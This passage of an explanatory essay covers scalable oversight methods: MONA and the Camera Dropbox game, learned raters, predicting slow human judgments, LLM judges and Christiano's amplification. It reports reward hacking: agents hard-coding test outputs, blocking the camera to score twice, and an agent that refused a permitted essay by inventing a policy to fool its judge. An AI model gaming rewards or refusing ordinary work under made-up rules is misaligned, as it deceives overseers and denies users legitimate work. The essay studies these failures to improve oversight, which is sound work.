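MONA gives no such protection within the programming step, where some agents hard-coded the expected output of each test. The researchers removed the incentive to do this with the length penalty of 0.002 per character. Ten lines that each check for one test might add 300 characters to a program, which would lower the reward by 0.6. Hard-coding would then increase the reward only if a program without it would fail more than six of the ten tests.

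So people who already knew about hard-coding guarded against it with a length penalty. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that this penalty also pushed the ordinary agents toward the trivial tests, because a program that returns the list unchanged is shorter than one that sorts it. In a second experiment, on simulated loan applications, MONA also prevented a two-step hack that ordinary training produced.

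### Perfect approval and added noise

Nobody can say exactly how far a language model's ratings differ from what a reflective overseer would say, so Farquhar and colleagues used a simple computer game in which they could vary the quality of approval precisely. The game, Camera Dropbox, is based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per game. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera to block its view and then get points for both boxes.

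If the honest solution takes five moves and the hack takes fifteen, they earn

1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85,

so an agent that counts all its rewards blocks the camera.

To construct perfect approval, the researchers wrote a second set of rewards that the agent never saw. These gave 1 point for the first box and took away 1 point for each further box, so the hack above would earn −0.15. The researchers then computed the best policy for these rewards, which pushes in one box and stops. The overseer's forecast for each action was the score this policy would get by continuing from there. In the terms used for Hugh, V and V* agreed because the researchers derived the approval from the behaviour they wanted.

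The agent was then trained with different planning horizons. With a horizon of M moves, the agent counts its own rewards for M moves and relies on the overseer's forecast for the rest. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, the maximum length of a game, is ordinary training. With perfect approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 pushed in a single box as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

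To imitate a less reliable overseer, the researchers added random noise to the forecasts. The noise followed a bell curve, and they varied its standard deviation up to at least 0.9. This is a lot for an agent that plans only one move ahead, because the forecasts for neighbouring positions differ so little. A move in the wrong direction wastes two moves, one out and one back, and so lowers an accurate forecast by only 0.02. If each of two forecasts has independent noise with standard deviation t, the agent prefers the better move with probability

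Φ(0.02 / (t√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With t at 0.01, it chooses correctly 92 per cent of the time. With t at 0.1, this falls to 56 per cent, and with t at 0.9 to 51 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin.

A longer horizon can make up for bad forecasts, because the agent then sees the full point for a box in the hole and not just a difference of 0.02. In the example above, an agent that looks seven moves ahead can find the honest solution on its own but cannot see the end of the hack. Farquhar and colleagues found a safe range of horizons like this in the game even with very noisy approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, and longer horizons made hacking more likely.

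An agent with no approval forecast also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it then hacked less than an agent with a very noisy forecast.

The safe range is wider when the hack is more complicated. In another version of the game, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could safely plan. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess low.

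An agent might also avoid the hack only because it never discovers it. To rule this out, the researchers started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent learned to stop blocking the camera and to push in one box, in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch needed.

These results support the theorem. They provide much less evidence about overseers, because the researchers could compute perfect approval only by first writing down the rewards they really wanted. If developers had such rewards for a real task, they could train on them directly. The noise was also unrelated to the hack, so it was as likely to lower the rating for blocking the camera as to raise it. Real raters make mistakes that follow a pattern, such as skipping the end of a long report, and an agent can learn the pattern.

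In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most hacks and the possible harm was limited. They intended MONA for later systems whose plans people cannot follow.

### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), independent researcher Nathan Heath tested letting an agent learn from an approval model that was itself trained on examples.

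Heath trained two simple classifiers on moves sampled from recorded games. One estimated the probability that a move came from a game that ended as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it came from a game in which the agent hacked. The agent's reward for a move was the first probability minus the second, so a move with estimates of 0.7 and 0.1 had a reward of 0.6.

The table sets Heath's best run with learned approval beside two results from the data that Google DeepMind released with the original work.

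| | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Did neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
| Who trained the agent | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Heath |

The two zeros in the first row have different explanations. The agent with perfect approval did the task honestly, while the agent with learned approval could hardly do it. The second agent's average score by the designers' true rewards was −0.363. An agent that wanders for the full 50 moves without pushing in a box loses 0.5, so this agent probably did little but wander in most of its games.

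Heath points out that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack." Blocking the camera takes more moves than the honest solution, and they have to come in the right order, so an agent that seldom gets one box into the hole is unlikely to get two in with the camera covered.

The short training is one likely reason for the failure. If a training step is one move, 1,536 steps are about 31 full games, compared with 20,000 for a million steps. Heath says that more training might have taught the agent either to behave as intended or to hack. A useful comparison would be an agent trained in the ordinary way for the same 1,536 steps. If it also never hacked, the absence of hacking under learned approval would not be evidence that learned approval prevents it.

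The classifiers may also have been too crude. They were logistic models, which give each feature of a move a weight and add up the weights. Such a model has trouble with a fact like "pushing left is good only if the box is on your left" unless someone supplies the right combinations of features. The best run used only 512 examples. Approval that is nearly the same for every move suppresses both hacking and honest work, and Heath could not tell whether this had happened or whether MONA was really holding the agent back.

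Heath also tried noisy and deliberately wrong approval, a longer horizon of four moves, 2,048 examples, a harder version of the game and up to 3,072 training steps. Frequent hacking did not return in any run with learned approval, and the most common problem was still failure at the task. Heath ran most settings only once. Heath had also changed the training program, for example by giving the agent a different kind of neural network, so approval is not the only difference between the last column of the table and the others.

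The most serious limitation, which a longer run would not remove, is that one of the classifiers learned from examples labelled as the hack the experiment was meant to prevent. Whoever labelled them had to know that agents might block the camera. MONA's main attraction is that it works when the overseer does not know what to look for. A designer who already knows the hacks can penalize them in ordinary training too.

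A more informative test would exclude all examples of camera-blocking from the classifiers' training data, train the agent for about a million steps, and repeat this many times. If the agent learned to push in one box and did not block the camera, that would be evidence that MONA works even when a learned approver has not been trained to recognize the unwanted behavior. Nobody appears to have published such a test since.

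### Learned ratings of single steps in language models

Other researchers have trained language models on learned ratings of individual steps, but without MONA. Most add up the ratings over a whole answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a model can then make up for a wrong step with a few highly rated ones.

For example, suppose a rater gives 0.9 to any step that looks like careful thinking, 0.8 to a correct step of a solution and 0.1 to a wrong one. If the scores are summed, an answer with five thinking steps and one wrong step gets 4.6, while an answer with three correct steps gets 2.4. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes scoring an answer by its worst step, which gives 0.1 and 0.8, so extra thinking steps no longer outweigh a wrong one.

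MONA would also stop ratings from adding up across steps, but the rater would still rate a thinking step higher (0.9) than a correct step (0.8). A myopic agent always chooses the step with the higher rating, so it could keep thinking and never answer. Scoring by the worst step has the same problem if the agent writes only thinking steps. The remedy in both cases is a rater that can detect when more thinking is no longer useful.

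*Stop Summation* reports other exploits that bear on MONA. Some models learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In another case, the scoring method penalized answers with many steps, and the model learned to write its whole answer as one step, which the rater could no longer judge piece by piece. MONA depends on steps small enough for the overseer to judge, so the designers, not the agent, have to decide where each step ends.

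In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learned to edit video using software tools. A learned judge rewarded good habits at each turn, such as looking at the footage and reflecting on the work, and a separate reward depended on the result. After the thirtieth update, the judge's ratings kept rising while the results got worse. The model continued to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a final edit. Each further look at the footage was reasonable by itself, but together they used up the model's allowed turns.

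The researchers largely solved this by phasing out the judge's ratings between updates 20 and 30 and then rewarding results alone. On three types of task, the model then scored 0.568, compared with 0.559 for a model trained only on results. This remedy works where results are easy to measure, but MONA is meant for tasks where they aren't. In those tasks, the overseer would have had to recognize when another look was unnecessary.

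Developers may not find out in time that a learned rater is unreliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a language model's grading instructions until its grades exactly matched human labels in 80 per cent of cases on a small set of software projects. With the same instructions, its grades matched in only 51.9 per cent of cases on the full set of 54 projects. An agent's score also rose after a meaningless change that suited the judge's phrasing. Such a change takes one step, so myopic training would reinforce it as readily as ordinary training does.

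## Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

The learned raters in these experiments mostly imitate quick judgments. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, and the research organization Ought tried to train a model to predict what people conclude when they take longer. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, his slides for a 2017 workshop talk, Evans linked the project to Christiano's design and described an agent that takes the action a person would rate highest after, for example, five days of thought.

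Collecting many five-day ratings is impractical. Signals that are easier to collect, such as snap judgments or advertising revenue, are correlated with slow judgments, so an agent trained on them might do well at first. Evans expected these signals to diverge from slow judgments eventually. The proposal therefore keeps the slow judgment as the target and uses the easier signals only to help predict it. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then having the learning program treat the quick ones as noisy labels.

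An overseer with 300 hours might, for example, spend half of them on 50 three-hour ratings and the other half on 9,000 one-minute ones.

### When quick ratings help and when they mislead

Let f(a) be the model's prediction of Hugh's careful rating of action a. A simple way to train it is to minimize

Σ (careful rating − f(a))² + λ Σ (quick rating − f(a))²,

where the first sum runs over the actions Hugh has rated carefully and the second over those he has rated quickly. The number λ sets how much a quick rating counts. If the model makes the same prediction for every message of a certain kind, the best prediction is a weighted average,

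f = (ns + λmq) / (n + λm),

where n careful ratings average s and m quick ratings average q.

Suppose Hugh has given each kind of message two careful ratings and 100 quick ones, and λ is 0.1. For each kind, the careful ratings then have a total weight of 2 and the quick ones a total weight of 10.

| Kind of message | Careful average | Quick average | Prediction | Hugh's true reflective approval |
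|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to pay the plumber | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| "Requested, not yet confirmed" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "All sorted for Thursday", when nobody has confirmed | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Quick ratings help with the reminder because 100 of them nearly cancel the effect of Hugh's bad mood during one of his two careful ratings. They mislead about the false message because every quick rating contains the same mistake, so an agent that maximizes f sends that message.

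Setting λ below about 0.067 would put the honest message ahead again, and developers could find a good value by testing predictions on careful ratings they had held back. But this works only if the careful ratings include the false message. If Hugh never rates it carefully, the model has only his quick ratings and predicts 0.95 for any λ above zero.

A more flexible model can predict the quick and careful ratings separately and learn when they differ. To do this, its input must include whatever causes the difference, such as the unanswered booking form.

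### The 2018 experiment

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested the proposal on two kinds of question. In Fermi comparisons, people estimated, without looking anything up, whether one quantity is smaller than another, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. In the other kind, people judged whether a claim by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Fact-checkers at the website Politifact supplied the correct answers for these claims.

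Volunteers gave a probability that each statement was true, and could then revise it twice as they got more time.

| | Fermi comparisons | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the quick judgment | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Further time for the medium judgment | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the slow judgment | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
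| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They plotted each person's squared error, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the right answer (0 or 1). Evans reported percentages of correct judgments from an earlier pilot, though it used paid participants and different questions and time limits. On Fermi comparisons, the quickest judgments (5 seconds) were right 59 per cent of the time and the slowest (up to 320 seconds) 79 per cent. On political claims, accuracy rose only from 56 per cent at 20 seconds to 65 per cent at up to 540 seconds.

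In the pilot, squared error on political claims tended to rise with time, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Someone who is always certain and right 65 per cent of the time has an average squared error of 0.35, higher than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50 per cent.

The learning programs in the 2018 study had to predict a particular person's slow judgment of a particular question. To simulate a developer who can collect only a few slow judgments, the researchers hid most of them during training, leaving about 10 per cent in one version and 3 per cent in another. The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

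| Method | Political claims: all / 10% / 3% of slow judgments | Fermi: all / 10% / 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 / 0.137 / 0.137 | 0.138 / 0.138 / 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 / 0.130 / 0.133 | 0.115 / 0.125 / 0.134 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 / 0.126 / 0.127 | 0.102 / 0.113 / 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 / 0.131 / 0.129 | 0.136 / 0.136 / 0.138 |
| Neural network in which judgments change steadily over time | 0.131 / 0.135 / 0.135 | 0.137 / 0.141 / 0.141 |
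| Regression on everyone's judgments of the question | 0.123 / 0.126 / 0.127 | 0.098 / 0.107 / 0.114 |
| Predict the right answer with certainty | 0.242 / 0.242 / 0.242 | 0.216 / 0.216 / 0.216 |
| Predict people's average response, given the right answer | 0.112 / 0.112 / 0.112 | 0.111 / 0.111 / 0.111 |

Nearest neighbours and matrix factorization are standard ways to recommend films from the ratings of viewers with similar tastes. The regression did about as well or better without using the identity of the person answering or the text of the question. The last two methods have an unfair advantage because they use the right answers.

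With only 3 per cent of the slow judgments, the best methods kept about two thirds of their advantage over always predicting 50 per cent. This is the kind of result the proposal aimed for. But nobody trained a program on that 3 per cent alone, so the table does not show how much the quick judgments contributed. The advantage was also small to begin with, especially on political claims.

### Why the dataset failed

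Evans and colleagues concluded that their data had serious limitations and were unlikely to be a good test. One reason was that the quick and slow judgments were too similar. People could stop early, so a "slow" judgment might take 30 seconds or less. If Hugh's careful rating is nearly always the same as his quick one, a program can do well by copying the quick one, so the experiment can't show whether it has learned anything about reflection.

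Differences between people also looked like noise. The researchers ranked people by their accuracy on half of their answers, then checked their accuracy on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two thirds were all equally skilled. The typical person had answered only five questions, so any real differences were hard to find, and methods that look for similar people had little data to use.

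The wording of the questions was no more useful, because the programs of 2018 could not learn which questions people find hard from fewer than 2,500 questions per task. Evans and colleagues recommended collecting more answers per person and choosing tasks that reward longer research. They also suggested questions without a right answer, such as how useful a paper is to a particular researcher. They had tried this but could not get enough data from volunteers.

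The failure is stronger evidence of problems with the dataset than with the proposal. Even the longest judgments took only a few minutes, and the programs knew almost nothing about the world. Language models have since removed the second limitation.

### Cheap labels for a model that already knows a lot

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a budget between good and bad labels when training a pretrained language model. The bad labels came from a much smaller model and cost a tenth as much as the good ones. They trained the model on the bad labels first, then on the good ones. The table shows the best accuracy on questions with two possible answers for each budget, in units where one good label costs $1.

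| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that should be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

For medium-sized labelling budgets, a mixture of cheap and good labels worked best. The model learned what the task was from enough cheap labels, and a few good ones then corrected it. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o mini scored 92 per cent on a general-knowledge test after training on only ten good labels, because it already contained the knowledge it needed and only had to learn what the task was.

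These results are encouraging for a developer with a capable model and only 50 careful ratings. However, the good labels were correct answers, which a model may already have learned, whereas it could not have learned Hugh's considered opinion of a particular action from a textbook. The lower-quality labels also contained a small model's mistakes rather than those that hurried people share.

Better labels can make a large difference when a model trains on them as rewards. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compares two copies of a model trained on the same medical task, one with the original labels and the other with revised ones. On 50 cases that physicians had labelled, accuracy rose from 28 per cent to 38.4 per cent with the original labels and to 51.9 per cent with the revised ones.

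More time does not always give a better label, though. It helps only if the rater uses it to find something out. In *JudgmentBench*, direct comparison beat rubric scoring and was also faster, taking people a median of 1.92 minutes compared with 4.73 for rubric scoring.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected the kind of paired quick and later ratings that the proposal needs. Their browser extension asked people to rate an AI system's answer immediately, and again after they had done something related to it, such as booking a trip. Over two weeks, eight people gave second ratings to 71 of 182 conversations. Most of the changes in trust were downward, often because people had checked the answer elsewhere. This pattern suggests that quick ratings of trust tend to be too high, which a model could learn, but eight people are too few to estimate how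 large the correction should be.

### Asking what Hugh would say

With the question-answering machine in Christiano's 2014 essay on Arbital, designers could skip the ratings and ask in English how Hugh would rate an action after a few hours. No machine could answer such a question usefully in 2014, but designers can now put it to any language model.

The expected rating is then easy to calculate. If the model gives a 60 per cent chance that Hugh would say 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that he would say 0.8, the expected answer is

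0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Some developers already compute scores this way. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) average the scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability a judge model assigns to each, and use the result as the reward. But they instruct the judge to rate how good the answer is, without mentioning what a particular person would think of it after studying it for an afternoon.

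Naming Hugh in the question does not ensure that the model predicts his judgment. The model may have learned to give its own opinion, or the opinion that raters liked, whatever name appears in the question. Its answer is a prediction of V* only if it tends to match what Hugh says after actually spending a few hours considering the action.

### Judges that reason before they score

Developers have mostly tried to improve AI judges by letting them think for longer, writing out their analysis before they give a score. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched this reasoning on and off in three small models and asked them which of two answers was better. In the largest model, which had four billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy from 60 to 79 per cent on difficult chats and from 77 to 96 per cent on reasoning problems, using 1.5 to 2.5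 times the computation. Reasoning also made the judge less easily swayed by longer answers or by a remark that most people preferred one of the two.

Safety questions were an exception. Reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy on them from 84 to 88 per cent, but a written rubric raised it to 95 per cent. A judge needs a policy to apply, which longer reasoning does not supply. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, likewise found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming, where a judge can check each step. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made judgments worse by introducing irrelevant considerations.

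Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how a judge improves as it reasons more. They trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and scored their agreement with it on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Amount of reasoning | Average length in tokens | Agreement with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The first 157 extra tokens raised agreement by 6 points, and the next 781 raised it by only 3. A somewhat larger judge that did not reason reached 87.8 after the same kind of training, so reasoning seemed to matter little on this measure.

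How well AI judges agree with human experts depends heavily on what they judge. In *MKA* (2026), an automated rater disagreed with the majority of experts on only 3.8 per cent of criteria. The experts were also nearly unanimous, because the criteria were objective checks, such as whether a computed value was correct.

Agreement is lower for whole pieces of work. The OpenAI grader described earlier agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time. It comes closer than most to predicting careful human judgment, because Patwardhan and colleagues trained it to compare work the way professionals did, and the professionals had spent over an hour on each comparison. It agreed with them less on work by capable OpenAI models, and it is itself based on one. An agent built from the same model as its judge may therefore get the least reliable ratings.

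*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared recent models with teaching assistants who had marked 56 student projects on a 100-point scale. Claude Opus 5.5's marks averaged 41 points lower than the teaching assistants' but correlated best with theirs, at 0.74. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks averaged only 10 points lower, with a correlation of 0.69. The models used a slightly different rubric and did not see the results of running the students' code.

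A few careful human marks would be very useful here. They would show that Opus marks too harshly, and a developer could then rescale its marks. With the best straight-line correction, the typical remaining error would be

√(1 − 0.74²) ≈ 0.67

times the spread of the assistants' marks for Opus, and 0.72 times for Gemini. The model that looked much worse would then be slightly better. No rescaling removes the rest of the error, which differs from project to project.

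### Training an agent against a reasoning judge

None of the answers in these tests were written to fool the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues then trained agents against their judges and used gpt-oss-120b to check the results. With judges that did not reason, every agent eventually got high scores from its own judge while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and giving the judge a rubric did not prevent it.

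With reasoning judges, the agents' scores rose from both the training judge and the larger model. This seemed to solve the problem, but the researchers' reading of the answers cast doubt on that.

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The agent, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a fake end-of-answer line, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy banning exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and the agent used the same strategy in all of them.

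The larger model kept giving these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about the trick. The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of a public test, GPT-4.1 preferred this agent's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time, which put the agent above Gemini 2.5.

So training preserved the gain in agreement but not the gain in quality. This is single-step exploitation, since each answer was scored separately. A person would have rejected the essay within seconds, so a quick human rating would have been closer to V* than a model's rating after a thousand tokens of reasoning. The larger model could not reveal the error because it made the same one. Although the judges and agents were small by current standards, a small agent fooled much larger judges.

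Agents trained with judges that reasoned at low effort exploited them more severely than agents trained with medium-effort judges. Agents got the best scores from the larger model only when their judge had learned from that model's written reasoning, and they got those scores by trickery. An agent trained with a judge that closely imitates its checker may learn what fools the checker.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a partial remedy for judges that use rubrics. It leaves out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so the agent cannot rely on any one of them. This improved scores from a stronger judge on new kinds of question, but that judge was also a model.

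Careful human ratings could serve as an independent check. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. Someone could estimate this growth by periodically taking a random sample of the agent's latest answers and rating them carefully. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 careful ratings give the average error to within about 0.04. At an hour per rating, each check would take one person about two and a half weeks. It would catch a trick that the agent uses in every answer, but not one it uses only rarely.

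### Thinking longer and predicting a person

A reasoning judge gives its own conclusion, whereas Christiano's question is about Hugh's. On questions of fact, such as whether the plumber has confirmed, the two conclusions should converge as the judge and Hugh get more time.

A judge that thinks for longer can reach a different answer from the one Hugh would reach on reflection when the answer depends on Hugh's preferences. Suppose Hugh's leaking tap could be repaired with a £5 washer or replaced for £200. The judge may work out that a new tap would save money over ten years. Hugh, after an afternoon's thought, would keep the old one because it came from his grandmother's house. More reasoning about costs would not help the judge predict his answer, but reading something he once wrote about the kitchen might.

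They also differ when Hugh would make a mistake even after thinking. In the 2018 experiment, a method that always predicted the right answer with certainty did worse than one that always predicted 50 per cent. On political claims, its squared error was 0.242, compared with 0.137 for the constant prediction. It was given the right answers but did not account for how doubtful or mistaken people would be. A method that was given the right answers and predicted people's average response to them had an error of 0.112.

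Training a model to find right answers may even make it worse at predicting people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models what share of human raters would apply a certain label, such as calling a post hateful. On the most disputed items, models trained to reason towards a single correct answer beat ordinary chat models in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Making them reason for longer did not clearly help. But ordinary chat models usually did better when told to think step by step, so the problem seems to be the training rather than reasoning itself.

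A model's thinking time is not a good substitute for a person's either. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that models tend to reason longer about questions on which people disagree. But the correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and the time people took was 0.25 at most.

These studies concern people's ordinary judgments, while deliberative polls come closer to measuring reflective ones. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), these polls aim to reveal what the public would think with the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Organizers survey a representative group, let its members deliberate, and survey them again, which gives researchers a record of views before and after reflection. Average opinions often change substantially.

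In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues tried to reproduce one such record, a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. They gave language models the profiles of 498 real respondents and had them debate. The simulated panel didn't match the real panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed.

In related experiments on other policy questions, the simulated citizens often changed their minds, as real ones do. But in five of six models, they reached nearly the same final positions whether or not they could see one another's arguments. Most of the change therefore did not come from hearing other views, even though the debates looked like deliberation. A model changed its mind much less if it restated its starting position in one line. The researchers had switched reasoning off, so models that reason might do better. Even so,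 the result is a reason not to treat a model's account of how Hugh would reflect as evidence of what he would conclude.

Nobody can predict an individual perfectly, because people are not perfectly consistent. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice 68 per cent of the time overall. If someone prefers one of the two answers with probability p each time, independently, the chance of choosing the same one twice is

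p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Even a perfect model of these people could therefore predict at most about 80 per cent of their individual choices. In Hugh's case, predicting the average of several careful ratings would be better, but each rating takes another few hours.

A developer could test the natural-language definition directly. The model would predict Hugh's considered ratings of several hundred actions, and Hugh would then spend three hours rating each of 20 actions drawn at random. The developer could then check whether the predictions were accurate, and whether they were closer to Hugh's considered ratings than the model's own ratings or Hugh's first impressions were. The developer would have to repeat the test after training an agent on the predictions, because training would have steered the agent toward actions that the model overrates. None of the studies above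 has run this test with human judgments that took hours.

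## Letting the overseer consult copies of the agent

If Hugh has three hours to rate an action that takes ten hours to understand, his considered rating will be badly informed, and even a perfect prediction of it will be no better. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano proposes that Hugh consult Arthur while deciding on a rating.

The rating of an action is what Hugh would say if Arthur, instead of taking the action, asked him to rate it. Before he answers, Hugh can question other copies of Arthur. Each reply is also an action, so each copy gives the reply Hugh would rate most highly, and Hugh could consult more copies before rating that reply. In principle, this defines the whole infinite regress before Arthur acts.

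During training, the system asks the real Hugh to rate a sample of actions and trains Arthur on his ratings. The regress starts with unaided ratings, because an untrained Arthur can't help Hugh. Training on these ratings makes Arthur a slightly better assistant, which makes Hugh's next ratings slightly better too. Christiano thought this could continue until the available technology, and no longer the overseer's ability, set the limit.

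### Two rounds on one contract

Suppose a plumbing firm offers to replace all the pipes in Hugh's house, and Arthur considers accepting its 60-page contract. Hugh needs ten minutes to read a page properly but has only three hours for each rating.

In the first round Hugh works alone. He reads 18 pages, finds nothing wrong and rates the action 0.7. He also answers many smaller questions, such as what a single page of some other contract would commit him to. He answers these well because each takes only ten minutes. Arthur trains on all these answers and learns to explain a single page about as well as Hugh can.

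In the second round, Hugh considers the same contract. He asks 60 copies of Arthur to summarize one page each and spends two hours reading the summaries. One copy reports that page 12 lets the firm change the type of pipe, and another reports that page 47 makes the customer pay for any change. Hugh uses his last hour to read both pages himself, then rates the action 0.2. Arthur trains on this rating and others like it until it can predict them from the contracts alone. In a third round, Hugh could compare ten firms by asking one question about each contract.

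Hugh's work with the copies is amplification, and training Arthur to give the same answers quickly is distillation. If every three-hour session draws on 60 answers from the round before, an answer from Arthur after the second round stands in for 61 sessions, and one after the fourth round stands in for 219,661. Those 219,661 sessions would take Hugh more than 300 years of full-time work if he did them all himself.

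Hugh can also ask a copy of the agent whether the plumber really confirmed Thursday. The copy will mention the unanswered booking form only if Hugh, with more help, would rate the honest reply above the false one.

### A judgment that more work leaves unchanged

Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes where such rounds might end. Let J be a function that takes a question and immediately returns an answer, both stored as computer files of at most one gigabyte. Hugh gets a question and a few days to answer it. He can write programs, run experiments, talk to a friend, and call J on any question he likes. Let R(J) be the function that returns the answer Hugh writes at the end. J is Hugh's considered judgment if

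J = R(J),

which means that several days' work with J's help would not change any of J's answers.

For example, Hugh can use J's answers to judge whether White can force a win from a given chess position. If it is White's turn, Hugh asks J the same question about the position after each legal move, and answers yes if J says yes to at least one. If it is Black's turn, he answers yes only if J says yes to all of them. If the game is already over, he answers without J.

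If J = R(J), J must be right about finished games, because Hugh is right about them. J must then be right about positions one move from the end, because Hugh's answers there depend only on finished games. The same argument works backwards to the opening position, so J is right about every position, though Hugh never looks more than one move ahead.

This requires every chain of questions to end, which Hugh can ensure by including a move count in each question. Otherwise two positions might lead only to each other, so that Hugh's answer about each would be J's answer about the other. J = R(J) would then hold whether J answered yes to both or no to both, even though the game is a draw.

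### Why such a function exists

Some questions have no stable yes-or-no answer. Suppose that on one question Hugh always writes the opposite of what J says. Then neither yes nor no satisfies J = R(J), but J can satisfy it by answering at random. If J says yes with probability p, Hugh says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two are equal when p is ½.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to all questions at once. There are finitely many files of up to one gigabyte, so a randomized J is a finite list of probabilities. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, and a mixture of any two lists is also in the set. Hugh can call J only a limited number of times in a few days, so a small change in J's probabilities makes only a small change in the probabilities of his answers. By the theorem, any continuous function from such a set to itself maps at least one point to itself, so there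 is a J with J = R(J).

### Stable answers that are bad

The theorem does not guarantee that this J is any good. Christiano imagined an answer that works like a virus, in that anyone who reads it writes it down as their own answer to whatever question they are working on. If J always returns this answer, Hugh reads it and writes it down again, so J = R(J). Christiano thought this extreme case unlikely, partly because Hugh can answer some questions without consulting J.

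Searching for the best plan carries a more ordinary risk. Hugh could think of a plan, ask J for the best plan, and keep whichever looks better to him. The plan that looks best to him is then stable, even if it is only the most persuasive plan and not the best one.

Hugh could guard against this by asking before each step whether it might introduce an error, and by repeating his checks in different ways. Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where error correction helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. If no amount of scrutiny were enough, Christiano would allow only questions whose chains must end, like the chess questions with a move count.

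Even if none of the answers are harmful, help is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Christiano writes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that the child would play terrible chess. An adult with only a few seconds per question would do badly too. He hopes an adult with a few days is past some threshold, because adults know to ask how to approach a question and would have time to use the answer.

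Chess gives some support to this hope, but chess games end in a definite result, which can be used to work out correct judgments of earlier positions. Political economy has nothing similar, and a wiser being might regard Hugh's considered judgment much as Hugh regards the child's.

### Predicting most answers and working out a few

Christiano's implementation uses a very good prediction program and a log in which Hugh's answer follows each question. J(Q) is the program's prediction of what would come next if someone added Q to the log. The system always returns this prediction. In 1 per cent of cases, it also chooses a training question, which Hugh works on for a few days with J's help, and adds the question and his answer to the log. If the program predicts the log perfectly, J = R(J), because Hugh's worked-out answer always follows the question. Each call to J takes a single prediction,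 so nobody has to run the infinite regress.

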